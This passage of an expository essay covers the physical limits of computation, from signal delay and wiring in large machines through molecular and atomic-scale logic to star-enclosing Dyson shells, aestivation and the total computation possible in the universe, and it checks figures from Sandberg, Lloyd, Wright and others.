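The last row describes a computer slightly smaller than the Earth. If it had to work as a single unit, it could run at only 25 cycles per second, or half that if each cycle had to allow time for a reply.

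Signals on a chip travel much more slowly than light because each wire takes time to charge. Sandberg assumes a tenth of the speed of light. At that speed, a signal can cross a chip and a reply can return within one nanosecond only if the chip's radius is at most 7.5 millimetres. A large AI processor exceeds this limit, so it cannot work as one synchronised unit at a gigahertz if its far corners have to answer each other in every cycle.

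Sandberg compares machines by the ratio of signal delay to cycle time. A ratio well below one means data from anywhere in the machine arrive before the next step. In the brain, signals take from a few to 100 milliseconds, and neurons fire at most about 100 times per second, so the ratio lies between about 0.1 and 10. For a chip with a one-nanosecond cycle, he gets 0.3. In his 1999 paper, he put the ratio at 0.01 or less for the processors of that time and noted that it was growing. Earley observes that clock speeds in consumer processors have stopped rising at 3 to 4 gigahertz. With the same signal speed, this gives a ratio of about 1.

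The brain and the single chip thus have similar ratios, although the chip is roughly ten million times faster. Larger machines are far beyond this range. Even at the speed of light, a signal needs nearly 8 nanoseconds to travel the height of the AI rack, or 23 cycles at 3 gigahertz. Crossing the Earth would take more than 100 million cycles.

Spacing racks out for cooling lengthens signal delays. A million racks stacked into a solid cube would be 118 metres wide, and light would cross it in 0.4 microseconds, but the cube would be hard to supply, cool or repair. In a single layer with as much floor space for aisles as for racks, the same racks would cover a square 1.2 kilometres wide, and light would take ten times as long to cross it.

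### Fast parts in a slow whole

Designers can keep a large computer useful despite a high ratio by dividing it into small units that each stay synchronised internally. They can combine these units into larger groups that exchange results less often, and repeat the grouping up to the whole machine. Present computers work this way. A core uses data from its own registers in every cycle, but data from memory takes many cycles to arrive, and data from another rack takes much longer.

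Sandberg finds the same arrangement in the brain. Local circuits handle most perception and movement quickly, and slower, brain-wide systems act when needed, so a person can react fast even though conscious thought takes hundreds of milliseconds. He infers that a mind running at human speed could extend over about 30,000 kilometres before light delay slowed it, as long as its local parts handled the urgent work. Much larger minds might add further, slower levels. The arithmetic of the delay is sound, but the conclusions about minds are conjecture from one example.

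Whether layers help depends on the task. In a weather simulation, the air in each small region depends mainly on the regions next to it, so each processor exchanges data mostly with its neighbours. A long calculation in which each step needs the previous result would run no faster on a planet-sized computer than on a single chip. Tasks between these extremes can be divided, but their parts must exchange a lot of data.

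A computer trains a large neural network by adjusting the network's numbers in a long sequence of steps, each of which starts from the result of the last. Within a step, data pass through the network's layers in order and then back again. If many chips share the work on each layer, they have to exchange results after every layer. In round numbers, a network of 100 layers might need 200 exchanges per step and a million steps in all, though a real run may differ considerably.

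In a hall 200 metres wide, light in optical fibre takes one microsecond per exchange. The delays add up to 200 seconds over the whole run, which hardly matters. Switches and software might raise the delay to 10 microseconds per exchange, for a total of about half an hour. If the chips were on opposite sides of the Earth, each exchange would take at least a tenth of a second and the total would be 230 days. In a layered arrangement, each site can keep a copy of the whole network, work on different data and exchange results with the others only once per step, which reduces the total delay to about 28 hours.

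Light delay is therefore a weak limit on a training run that lasts for months in one building. It matters more if someone adds chips to finish the same run much faster. If each step needs 200 exchanges of 10 microseconds, it takes at least 2 milliseconds however many chips share the arithmetic, so a million steps take at least 33 minutes. Using more data in each step can reduce the number of steps, but only while the network still learns as much from the same amount of data. Sending large amounts of data through links of limited capacity takes additional time, which may matter sooner than the delay.

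### The volume of the wires

Long connections delay signals and also take up space. Suppose a machine of size R has a fixed number of processors per cubic metre, each with a fixed number of links to distant parts. The number of links grows as R³ and their average length as R, so if the wires keep the same thickness, their total volume grows as R⁴. The processors' volume grows only as R³, so beyond some size wires fill most of the machine.

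Sandberg works this out for "Zeus", his design for a diamond computer 9,000 kilometres in radius. Its processors are 0.3 millimetres wide and have 100 links each, with only one link in a hundred being long. Each link has a cross-section of 10^-14 square metres, the area of a square 100 nanometres on a side. Even so, the links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors. Under the same assumptions, links and processors would take up equal space in a sphere about 4 kilometres in radius.

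Connecting every processor directly to every other would be far worse. The number of links would grow as R⁶ and their volume as R⁷, so doubling the radius would require 128 times as much wire in a machine with only eight times the volume. Sandberg avoids this with a "small-world" network, in which most links are local but a few long ones let a message reach any processor in a small number of hops, though each hop adds some delay.

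His optical links may also be too thin, because at 100 nanometres wide they are narrower than the wavelength of visible light. The silicon channels that carry infrared light on present chips have a cross-section of roughly 10^-13 square metres, ten times that of his links, and need gaps between them to keep signals from leaking across. With channels of that size, the links would fill half the machine at a radius of about 400 metres or less. Sending several signals at different wavelengths through one channel would recover some of the space.

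Sandberg puts the processors of Zeus in a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface and fills the interior with their connections, much as the human brain has its cortex on the outside and its long fibres inside. Of the layouts he considers, this one uses the volume best. It also puts the parts that produce most of the heat next to the surface that releases it.

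## Denser materials and the distance from present hardware to the ultimate bound

Denser material brings the parts of a computer closer together and can fit more of them into each kilogram. The table lists five options in order of how many bits a cubic centimetre could store. It also gives the energy that holds each material together and the shortest time in which a bit could change, which that energy limits. The figures for white dwarf and nuclear matter are rough estimates.

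| Material | Bits per cubic centimetre | Time per change (seconds) | Binding energy (joules) | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon chips | 5 × 10^13 | 10^-12 to 10^-11 | 4 × 10^-19 per bond | In mass production |
| Molecular machinery | 10^19 to 10^22 | 10^-10 | 6 × 10^-19 per bond | Parts simulated |
| One bit per atom | 2 × 10^23 | 10^-15 | 6 × 10^-19 per bond | Built for small numbers of atoms |
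| White dwarf matter | 10^29 | 10^-17 | 4 × 10^-15 per nucleus | Only conceived |
| Nuclear matter | 10^38 to 10^40 | 10^-24 to 10^-21 | 10^-12 per particle | Only conceived |

The value for silicon comes from a one-terabyte microSD card, which measures 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres and uses about a billion atoms per bit. The whole 2026 AI rack averages only 4 × 10^8 bits per cubic centimetre, because memory chips take up so little of its volume.

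Silicon transistors switch within a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), but a processor's clock cycle lasts about 300 picoseconds. The National Academies explain that a signal typically passes through about 20 gates in a row during one cycle. Each gate has to charge wires and often several more transistors, and the cycle must be long enough for the slowest path on the chip.

### Rod logic

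Machines whose parts are single large molecules could be much smaller than transistors. Drexler studied such machines in his MIT thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991). His best-known computer design, rod logic, uses sliding rods one nanometre wide. The rods have knobs and cross at right angles. Each rod has two positions, and in one of them its knob blocks the rod it crosses. If several input rods cross an output rod, the output rod can slide only when none of them blocks it. This makes a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 0, and NOR gates alone can form any digital circuit.

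In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) describes Drexler's reference processor, which has a million gates of about 16 cubic nanometres each and 10,000 memory registers, and fits into a cube 400 nanometres wide. It would weigh 10^-16 kilograms, run at about a billion cycles per second and use 60 nanowatts. Each gate would lose 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, less than a hundredth of the Landauer limit. The registers do erase bits, and erasing all 10,000 every cycle would take at least 29 nanowatts, about half the total.

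If every gate operates in every cycle, a kilogram of these processors performs 10^31 gate operations per second and releases 600 megawatts of heat from a volume of about two thirds of a litre. A single processor would be easy to cool, but no known cooling system could keep a solid kilogram of them from vaporising when run at full speed.

Drexler aimed for an error rate of 10^-12. If this applies to each gate operation, one processor would make about a thousand errors per second. Merkle (1991), in *Reliability of nanocomputers*, points out that larger parts would solve the problem. A part twice as large in each dimension is twice as stiff. The probability that thermal motion pushes a part beyond a given distance falls exponentially with stiffness, so the error rate would be roughly squared, to 10^-24. The gates would then take up eight times as much space.

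Mechanical gates are also slow for their size, because atoms are thousands of times heavier than electrons and a push travels through a rod at only the speed of sound. Freitas estimates their shortest switching time at about 50 picoseconds and expects that electronic devices could be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster.

Molecules could store data more densely than rod logic could process it. Drexler's registers would hold about 10^19 bits per cubic centimetre. He also proposed a polymer tape on which a hydrogen or fluorine atom at each position marks a 0 or a 1. Sandberg estimates the tape's density at 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre, including space for packing and reading devices, and Freitas estimates about 10^22. DNA, at 32 atoms per bit, stores about 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre.

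### Links and joints

*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) replaces sliding rods with stiff links that turn on joints, which avoids most of the friction. Its basic part, the lock, consists of two hinged parallelograms connected by a link. At rest, the connecting link is parallel to the sides of both parallelograms, and either parallelogram can swing to the right. When one swings, it tilts the connecting link out of parallel with the sides of the other, which jams the other in place. The lock can therefore be in the states (0,0), (1,0) or (0,1), but never (1,1).

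Another part, the balance, is a beam that an input pushes at its centre. If a lock holds one end still, the other end has to move, so the push takes one of two paths depending on the data. Merkle and colleagues show how to build NAND gates and memory from locks and balances. A four-phase clock moves the data from cell to cell, and running it backwards returns the data to where they came from. The same parts can therefore form reversible gates.

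A molecular lock modelled with 120,695 carbon and hydrogen atoms measures 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres. At 100 million movements per second, each joint would lose about 2.4 × 10^-27 joules per movement, and the whole lock about ten times as much. The lock's loss is roughly 100,000 times less than the Landauer limit, so the low friction would bring its full benefit only in circuits that erase almost nothing.

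The friction figure comes from simulations by Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017), in *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines*. A joint with so little friction would take too long to slow down measurably in a simulation, so they calculated the friction from the joint's random thermal movements.

The lock weighs 1.8 × 10^-21 kilograms. A kilogram of locks would make 6 × 10^28 movements per second and release about 1,300 watts of heat. A kilogram of rod logic would perform nearly 200 times as many operations per second but release almost half a million times as much heat. The lock's moving parts would be under little strain, since the largest force on them is less than a thousandth of the force that breaks a single carbon bond.

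These figures leave out losses in the clock, and Merkle and colleagues warn that closely packed joints might cause more friction than isolated ones. Nobody has built the molecular lock, and there is no established way to assemble such a structure atom by atom. Existing micromachining could produce a much larger version, and Merkle's team estimates that a chip 2.8 centimetres on a side could hold the equivalent of the 2,200 transistors in Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Material Logic* reports a complete set of working mechanical gates, but the project had not yet joined them into a circuit that computes.

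### One bit per atom

A cubic centimetre of diamond contains 1.8 × 10^23 atoms. Freitas considers storing data in the crystal by leaving out individual atoms, possibly at very low temperatures to keep the gaps from moving. Storing a full bit at every position would be difficult, because random data would leave half the positions empty and the remaining atoms would hardly form a crystal. With one position in ten empty, each position stores at most 0.47 bits.

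Other methods keep all the atoms in place. Lloyd noted in 2000 that physicists already stored bits in single trapped ions and in the spins of single nuclei, and he saw no physical reason why a large piece of matter could not store bits the same way. Reading 10^23 bits one after another at 10^12 bits per second would take about 3,000 years, so such a memory would need a vast number of parallel connections.

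Chemical bonds limit how fast such a material can compute. A change that happens f times per second involves an energy of about hf, where h is Planck's constant. At 10^15 changes per second this is 6.6 × 10^-19 joules, slightly more than the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. Much faster changes involve enough energy to break the bonds that hold the switch together. This limit is approximate, since the Margolus–Levitin bound would allow 3.6 × 10^15 changes per second for the energy of one bond. Only electrons could change at close to these rates, because even in diamond the atoms vibrate at most about 4 × 10^13 times per second.

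Another of Lloyd's calculations gives a similar limit. When two charged particles perform a logic operation through the electrical force between them, the operation takes about 215 times as long as light needs to travel from one to the other. For neighbouring atoms in diamond, this is about 10^-16 seconds.

Lloyd multiplies 10^25 nuclei per kilogram by 10^15 operations per second per nucleus and gets 10^40 operations per second for a kilogram of ordinary matter. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would release 3 × 10^19 watts of heat, more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. To stay below a megawatt, it could erase at most one bit per 30 trillion operations, including bits erased to correct errors.

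### Matter from dead stars

A white dwarf is the core that a star like the Sun leaves behind when it runs out of fuel. Its matter can be a million times as dense as water. The electrons no longer belong to particular atoms, and the nuclei, mostly carbon and oxygen, form a lattice among them. Sandberg proposes storing a bit in each nucleus by making it either carbon-12 or carbon-13, both of which are stable. This gives up to 10^29 bits per cubic centimetre. Rewriting such a bit would mean replacing the nucleus, so for computing he suggests using nuclear spins instead, without claiming that this would work. The nuclei vibrate about 10^17 times per second, so a switch that moved them could hardly be faster than that.

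Only the gravity of a whole star keeps white dwarf matter this dense. Its pressure is about 3 × 10^21 pascals, and a kilogram taken out of the star would explode with the energy of about a thousand tonnes of TNT. White dwarf matter saves space and shortens signal delays, but at one bit per atom a kilogram of it would store no more than a kilogram of diamond, because both contain about 5 × 10^25 nuclei.

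Neutron stars contain nuclear matter, in which protons and neutrons touch. Sandberg puts its upper limit at 10^40 bits per cubic centimetre, based on a density of 10^17 grams per cubic centimetre. He seems to have confused the units, because the usual value is about 2 × 10^17 kilograms per cubic metre, or 2 × 10^14 grams per cubic centimetre. At that density and one bit per particle, the limit is about 10^38 bits per cubic centimetre. A kilogram of nuclear matter contains 6 × 10^26 protons and neutrons, so it would store only 12 times as many bits as a kilogram of diamond.

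Nuclear matter may be unable to hold a pattern. Sandberg notes that most of a neutron star is probably a superfluid, which has no fixed structure. Vortices in the fluid might store some data, though at low density. Deeper inside, nuclear matter may mix with free quarks and form droplets, rods and sheets, but physicists don't know whether such structures would be stable in a cold computer.

He gives 4 × 10^-24 seconds as the natural timescale of nuclear reactions. A change that fast involves an energy equivalent to a proton's mass, about 150 times the energy that binds the proton to its neighbours. By the same reasoning as for chemical bonds, a stable nuclear structure could change only about 10^21 times per second.

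### Energy in the mass of particles

The bonds in a kilogram of diamond have a total energy of about 6 × 10^7 joules. Lloyd's bound counts all the energy equivalent to the kilogram's mass, which is 1.5 billion times as much. To reach a rate comparable to that bound, every proton and neutron would have to change once every 4 × 10^-24 seconds. That adds up to 1.4 × 10^50 changes per second, the same as Bremermann's limit. The entire mass of each particle would have to take part in the computation, but in a stable material almost none of it can.

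Known processes release little of this energy. Fusing hydrogen into helium converts 0.7 percent of the mass to energy. Annihilating antimatter with matter converts all of it, but making the antimatter takes at least as much energy as the annihilation releases.

Controlling the released energy would be harder still. Lloyd calculates that the ultimate laptop could make at most about one error per 10^10 operations, because it could not radiate away the disorder from more frequent errors fast enough. Even at that error rate, about 4 × 10^26 watts would have to flow through it, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

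His example of real matter under such conditions is a collision between two heavy nuclei in the accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The collision lasts about 10^-25 seconds, long enough for roughly 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits. Physicists could in principle program it by setting the initial motion and internal states of the nuclei, but he expects it to compute little beyond its own behaviour.

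### Dividing the gap

The 2026 rack performs 1.4 × 10^17 bit operations per second per kilogram, and the ultimate laptop's 5.4 × 10^50 is 33.6 orders of magnitude higher. The last column of the table shows how long each step would take if computing density doubled every two years.

| Step | Bit operations per second per kilogram after the step | Orders of magnitude gained | Known engineering route | Years |
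|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better CMOS | 6 × 10^19 | 2.6 | Yes | 17 |
| Reversible operation in molecular parts | 6 × 10^28 | 9.0 | Only for a small part | 60 |
| Atomic size and speed | 10^40 | 11.3 | No | 75 |
| Release of mass-energy | 5.4 × 10^50 | 10.7 | No | 71 |

The gain from CMOS is 420-fold, which is how much the complete rack's operations per joule could still improve under the central estimate of the CMOS limit. This gain assumes that each kilogram still releases about 126 watts of heat. At that heat output, a machine at the Landauer limit could erase 4 × 10^22 bits per second per kilogram. The first three of the nine orders of magnitude for reversible operation therefore come from reaching the Landauer limit, and only the other six strictly require logic that avoids erasure.

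That step ends with the molecular lock, with each movement counted as one bit operation. This is probably too high by a factor of about ten, because a complete gate needs several locks and the clock also adds mass. Engineers have built reversible silicon chips, but the measured saving of about 30 percent is less than a fifth of an order of magnitude.

Of the 11.3 orders of magnitude for atomic size and speed, about four come from replacing a lock of 120,695 atoms with single atoms, and seven from raising the rate from 10^8 to 10^15 changes per second. Smaller parts and reversible operation depend on each other, so dividing the gain between them is partly arbitrary. Molecular gates that erased a bit in every operation would release at least 160 megawatts of heat per kilogram at the lock's rate. Reversible gates as large as present transistors would perform fewer operations per kilogram than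 ordinary gates.

Engineers therefore have a reasonably clear idea of how to achieve less than three of the nearly 34 orders of magnitude, and simulations support most of another nine. A computer with one bit per atom would violate no known law of physics, although nobody knows how to build a large one. Releasing mass-energy looks much less likely, since it would require turning protons and neutrons into radiation and then controlling that radiation.

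### Lloyd's 250 years

Lloyd's 2000 paper ends with a similar extrapolation. If computers kept improving at the pace of Moore's law, which he describes as a doubling every two years, they would need 250 years to gain the 40 orders of magnitude between the machines of the time and the ultimate laptop. At the same pace, the 2026 rack would need about 220 years. The rack's gap is smaller partly because computers have improved since 2000, and probably also because Lloyd's starting figure of 10^10 operations per second does not count every gate operation.

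He thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long. He wrote that Moore's law is "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and that it will therefore break down at some point. He also left open whether matter can compute at all under the extreme conditions that the last steps require.

Progress since then supports his caution about processors. He calculated that two more decades of the trend would bring computing down to the scale of individual atoms, but in 2026 the control terminal of a single transistor still holds about 280 electrons. Memory has come closer to his expectations. He estimated the density in 2000 at one bit per square micrometre and thought it could conceivably rise by a further factor of 10^8 within fifty years. The microSD card stores about 50,000 bits per square micrometre of its surface, which covers more than half of those eight orders of magnitude.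 Manufacturers achieved much of this increase by stacking layers of memory cells, a method that works less well for processors because each additional layer produces more heat.

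## Computers the size of planets and stars

Computing density matters most when matter, space or time is scarce. A builder who had a whole planet or star to use and wanted the most total computation would care more about how many operations each joule supports and how much heat the machine can shed than about density. Such a machine could be slow and spread out. Sandberg concludes in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* that heat would force a planet-sized computer to be either reversible or mostly passive memory.

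### A planet made of diamond

Zeus, Sandberg's design for a diamond computer 9,000 kilometres in radius, would have a mass of about 10^25 kilograms, 1.8 times that of the Earth. He suggests collecting the carbon from the cores of gas planets or from a star. Reversible circuits would do the computing, and molecular devices would store the data. A shield around the sphere would block cosmic rays and hold the radiators, and fusion reactors outside the shield would supply power.

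Zeus runs at 4 kelvins. At that temperature its surface radiates 10^10 watts more than it absorbs from the cosmic background radiation, which fills space at about 3 kelvins. This is as much power as 240 LineShines use, and it allows 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures per second.

Sandberg's design for Zeus would perform about 5 × 10^40 operations per second, not up to 10^49 as he states. He counts 5 × 10^37 processors, each performing one operation per picosecond. But the outer layer that holds them has a volume of 1.4 × 10^18 cubic metres, and each processor takes up 2.7 × 10^-11 cubic metres, so only about 5 × 10^28 fit. Sandberg expects each processor to be a cluster of much smaller ones, which he thinks could raise the rate by a factor of up to 10^12. If the whole layer stored data instead, he estimates it could hold up to 10^47 bits, or roughly one for every two atoms.

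At 5 × 10^40 operations per second, Zeus would perform about 30 times fewer operations per kilogram than the 2026 AI rack, but 2 × 10^20 times as many in total. Keeping its power use to 10^10 watts looks very hard. Each operation could release only 2 × 10^-31 joules, a hundred-thousandth of the estimated loss in one movement of the molecular lock, which runs 10,000 times more slowly. If every operation lost as much energy as one lock movement, Zeus could perform only 4 × 10^35 operations per second. Communication would also have to be nearly lossless. If each transmitted bit dissipated k_B T, the entire power supply would support only about 70 bits per second through each link.

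Gravity limits the size of such a sphere. In a ball of uniform density ρ and radius R, the pressure at the centre is

P = 2πGρ²R²/3,

where G is the gravitational constant. Sandberg assumes that diamond fails when the work of pushing two neighbouring atoms together equals the energy of their bond. This happens at about 1.6 × 10^11 pascals, which a diamond sphere reaches at a radius of 9,760 kilometres. Halving the density would double the permitted radius and quadruple the mass. The estimate is rough, and it concerns the machine's structure rather than solid matter in general, since the iron at the Earth's centre stays solid at more than twice this pressure. Sandberg also considers supporting larger bodies with fast streams of magnetic pellets or with electric repulsion between the parts, but building several separate spheres would be simpler.

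### A shell around a star

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors, an arrangement now called a Dyson sphere. A rigid shell would not stay centred on the star, so the collectors would have to be a swarm of satellites. The calculations treat the swarm as a thin shell.

The shell cannot store a star's output for long, so it must radiate as much power as it receives. If the star's power is L, a shell of radius R settles at the temperature T for which L = 4πR²σT⁴, ignoring the background radiation. A larger shell is therefore colder, and each erasure takes less energy.

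Sandberg assumes that the shell can turn only a fraction 1 − T_u/T of the energy into work, where T_u is the temperature of the background. The number of bits erased per second is then

I = L/(k_B T ln 2) × (1 − T_u/T).

A colder shell needs less energy to erase each bit but has less work available for erasing them. The erasure rate I is highest at T = 2T_u, or 6 kelvins, where I = L/(4k_B T_u ln 2). Around the Sun, which emits 4 × 10^26 watts, the shell would be so large that sunlight would take 26 days to reach it. Sandberg reports a rate of 1.2 × 10^50 erasures per second, but his formula gives 3.5 × 10^48. The reported rate cannot be right, because even using all the Sun's power to erase bits at 3 kelvins would give only 1.4 × 10^49 erasures per second.

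The formula itself also seems wrong. It describes an engine that runs on the temperature difference between the shell and empty space, although the difference between the star and the shell is far larger. The astronomer Jason Wright uses the latter. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, obtains

I = (4/3) × L/(k_B T ln 2) × (1 − T/T*),

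where T* is the temperature of the star's surface, about 5,800 kelvins for the Sun. The factor of 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy per joule than heat that flows into a large body at the same temperature. In this formula, making the shell larger and colder always helps, until the background radiation begins to warm it. The table applies it to the Sun.

| Shell temperature (kelvins) | Radius (Earth–Sun distances) | Bits erased per second | Bits erased per second per square metre |
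|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 4 × 10^46 | 7 × 10^24 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 1.7 × 10^47 | 2 × 10^23 |
| 30 | 170 | 1.8 × 10^48 | 2 × 10^20 |
| 6 | 4,300 | 9 × 10^48 | 2 × 10^18 |

The 300-kelvin shell would erase about 10^22 times as many bits per second as all the AI hardware of 2026 can process. These rates do not limit reversible operations.

Sandberg's second design, Uranos, is a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, where it reaches 395 kelvins. He assumes that it turns 30 percent of the sunlight into work, which would let it erase about 3 × 10^46 bits per second, 10^14 times as many as Zeus. He suggests that bodies like Zeus could orbit outside the swarm and serve as its memory.

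### Nested shells and the cost of matter

A shell at 300 kelvins emits all the energy it receives as infrared light. Bradbury (1999), in *Matrioshka Brains*, proposed surrounding the star with several shells nested like Russian dolls, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, cites Bradbury's estimate of 10^42 operations per second from 10^26 watts. This allows 10^-16 joules per operation, two or three times the energy needed to charge and discharge the control terminal of a present-day transistor.

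Wright shows that nesting shells gains nothing if the computers work at the Landauer limit. By his formula, a shell's rate of computation is proportional to the difference between 1/T for the radiation it emits and 1/T for the radiation it receives. Suppose the starlight is at 5,800 kelvins, an inner shell is at 1,000 and an outer shell is at 300. The inner shell contributes 1/1,000 − 1/5,800 and the outer one 1/300 − 1/1,000. The sum is 1/300 − 1/5,800, exactly what the outer shell would achieve alone. If the engines fall short of the ideal, adding an inner shell lowers the total.

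In hardware far above the Landauer limit, by contrast, the energy used per operation may hardly depend on temperature. The same energy can then do useful work several times, each time ending up as heat at a lower temperature. Wright calculates that five shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvins, could together do work equal to 3.56 times the star's output. A single shell's work cannot exceed the star's output. Bradbury's figure of 10^-16 joules is far above the limit, so his nested shells would help the hardware he had in mind, though by less than a factor of four.

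Most of the matter would go into the coldest shell. The shells at 1,000 and 300 kelvins would do work equal to 1.5 times the star's output, with about a millionth of the area of the 10-kelvin shell. Even a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take roughly an Earth's mass of material. If mass is proportional to area, the erasure rate of a large shell grows only as the fourth root of its mass, so doubling the rate would take 16 times as much matter.

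A builder with too little matter to enclose a star should place it close to the star, where sunlight is more intense. Wright finds that the best distance for extracting work is about 1.6 stellar radii from the star's centre. A collector there would reach about 4,500 kelvins, too hot for any known solid machine, so in practice it would orbit as close as its parts could survive. He concludes that real Dyson spheres would probably be small and hot. The argument assumes that matter is worth conserving, which seems likely for any builder with other uses for it.

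### Waiting for a colder universe

The cosmic background radiation cools as the universe expands, so a computer that sheds its heat into that radiation could later erase more bits with the same energy.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that old civilisations may have gathered resources early and then gone dormant until the universe is colder. They call this aestivation, the word for animals sleeping through a hot summer. It is one possible explanation for why astronomers see no sign of aliens.

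The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so the temperature of the background radiation will fall exponentially. After about 1.4 trillion years it will drop below 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvins, but a computer's surroundings will not get colder than that. Accelerating expansion creates a horizon, a distance beyond which nothing can ever reach us, and theory predicts that this horizon emits faint thermal radiation at that temperature, much as a black hole does. A joule could then erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can today, and the mass-energy of the Earth could power more erasures than that of the entire observable universe could now.

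Dyson argued in 1979 that life in an endlessly cooling universe could think an unlimited number of thoughts with a finite supply of energy, by working ever more slowly and using ever less energy. With a lowest temperature, however, a finite supply allows only a finite number of erasures.

A computer's own heat would keep it far from the floor. If a civilisation filled a sphere 160 million light-years in radius, the size of a supercluster of galaxies, and used a single watt, its temperature would still be 2.8 × 10^-11 kelvins. Lower power means a lower temperature and therefore more erasures in total, at the price of a longer wait. Sandberg and colleagues calculate what such a civilisation could do with the energy of all the ordinary matter in its supercluster:

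- To finish within 10^33 years, before protons might decay, it would use 5.7 × 10^21 watts and run at 7.6 × 10^-6 kelvins. The paper prints 10^80 erasures for this case, but dividing the energy by the cost per bit gives about 10^90.
- At 10^-8 kelvins, which they consider more realistic, it would use about 10^10 watts, no more than Zeus, and erase 10^93 bits in nearly 10^45 years.
- Close to the floor it could erase 10^115 bits, but would have to wait 10^17 years after each one for the heat to escape.

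The same energy, used today at 3 kelvins, would erase about 6 × 10^84 bits. On these figures, waiting would realistically multiply the number of bits erased by a few hundred million, rather than by 10^30. The cosmic background will reach 10^-8 kelvins in about 270 billion years.

### Whether waiting helps

The economist Robin Hanson, the physicist Jess Riedel and Charles Bennett, who showed how a reversible computer can clear its garbage, dispute the argument in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They point out that a computer need not put its entropy into the background radiation, because other matter can absorb it as long as that matter is not yet in equilibrium.

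Take a hot body and a cold one. A heat engine running between them can power the erasure of bits and put their entropy into the colder body. This can continue until both have the same temperature. The number of bits erased is at most

N = (S_max − S)/(k_B ln 2),

where S is the combined entropy of the two bodies at the start and S_max their entropy in equilibrium. The temperature of the background does not appear, so the number is the same today as in a trillion years. Bennett and colleagues trace the case for waiting to a hidden assumption that a civilisation's energy store can deliver work but cannot take in entropy. Today's universe is full of stars, planets and gas that could take in a great deal.

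Waiting begins to pay only when a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it. What remains is the difference between that matter and the background. A body with heat capacity C and temperature T_R can then erase

N = C/(k_B ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

bits by cooling to the background temperature T. For a body at 300 kelvins, a background of 0.03 kelvins allows about a hundred times as many erasures as one of 3 kelvins. A civilisation that instead used each slight drop in temperature as it happened would gain almost nothing from the later drops, because the yield of each is proportional to its square. Even at this stage there is an alternative to waiting. The civilisation could enclose some of the background radiation in a large box and treat it as another body that can absorb entropy.

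The reply seems right about the thermodynamics, and it also weakens aestivation as an explanation for why we see no signs of other civilisations. Sandberg and colleagues measure resources mainly in energy, and a typical star loses less than 0.1 percent of its mass as light, so they see little reason to interfere with stars. In Bennett and colleagues' accounting, when starlight spreads into cold space, the chance to use it to erase bits is permanently lost. A patient civilisation would therefore have reason to bring as much matter as possible under its control now. However, Bennett and colleagues warn that the background radiation may have too few distinct states within a finite region to absorb entropy as their model assumes, which would undermine both arguments.

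They also doubt that running a computer more slowly is always better. Slowing down reduces friction, but if errors occur at a constant rate over time, more of them occur during each operation. The entropy per operation is then lowest at some intermediate speed.

Places colder than the background already exist. A black hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-17 kelvins, and Sandberg and colleagues calculate that such holes will stay colder than the background for another 520 billion years. A civilisation could in principle put its entropy there without waiting for the background to cool, although heat at such a low temperature would leave the computer extremely slowly.

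### Totals for the whole universe

The largest total applies the Margolus–Levitin bound to everything we could have received signals from since the big bang. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, multiplies the density of matter ρ by c² to get the energy per unit of volume, by (ct)³ for the volume that light could have crossed in the age of the universe t, and by t/ħ for the number of operations per joule over that time. The result is

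ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10^120 operations.

Lloyd calculates the memory by imagining all matter turned into radiation, as in the ultimate laptop, and gets 10^90 bits. If gravity can store information as efficiently as it does in a black hole, the area formula raises this to 10^120 bits. For comparison, the AI hardware of 2026 would perform about 5 × 10^32 bit operations in a year at full speed.

Lloyd's numbers can serve as an upper limit on what any computer could have done so far, or as a lower limit on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe's history. A third interpretation, which Lloyd calls potentially more controversial, is that the universe is itself a computer that has mostly computed its own evolution. The upper limit is open to Jordan's objection because it assumes that every operation ends in a new distinguishable state.

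In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman estimate how much computation remains possible in the future. They imagine machines that spread out from a central computer at almost the speed of light, convert the matter they meet into radiation and beam it back. Because space keeps expanding, energy can return only from within half the distance to the horizon, which is an eighth of the volume. The expansion also stretches the radiation, leaving on average an eighth of its energy. The central computer can collect one sixty-fourth of the energy inside the horizon, or somewhat more when they allow for the matter that still slows the expansion, for a total of about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. At the lowest possible temperature, this would be enough to erase 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

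The total nearly matches Lloyd's because, apart from numerical factors, both equal the square of the ratio of a time to the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds. Lloyd uses the present age of the universe, while Krauss and Starkman use a time set by its rate of expansion, and the two times are now almost equal. The totals count different things, though. Krauss and Starkman's future total counts bits processed at the Landauer limit, so a reversible computer could perform more operations with the same energy.

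Krauss and Starkman calculate that computers working where they find their matter, and sending home results instead of energy, would do only about a sixth as much computing as a central computer, because each has limited time before it loses contact with the centre. If the acceleration of the universe's expansion grows stronger with time, the horizon's temperature rises and early computing takes less energy than late computing. In one of their examples, scattered computers could then do up to 10^10 times as much as a central one, though the overall total is much smaller.

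From their total, they conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years, which is enough time for 400 doublings at 18 months each. That many doublings multiply a quantity by about 10^120. A computer confined to a planet or a star would run out of energy and matter much sooner.

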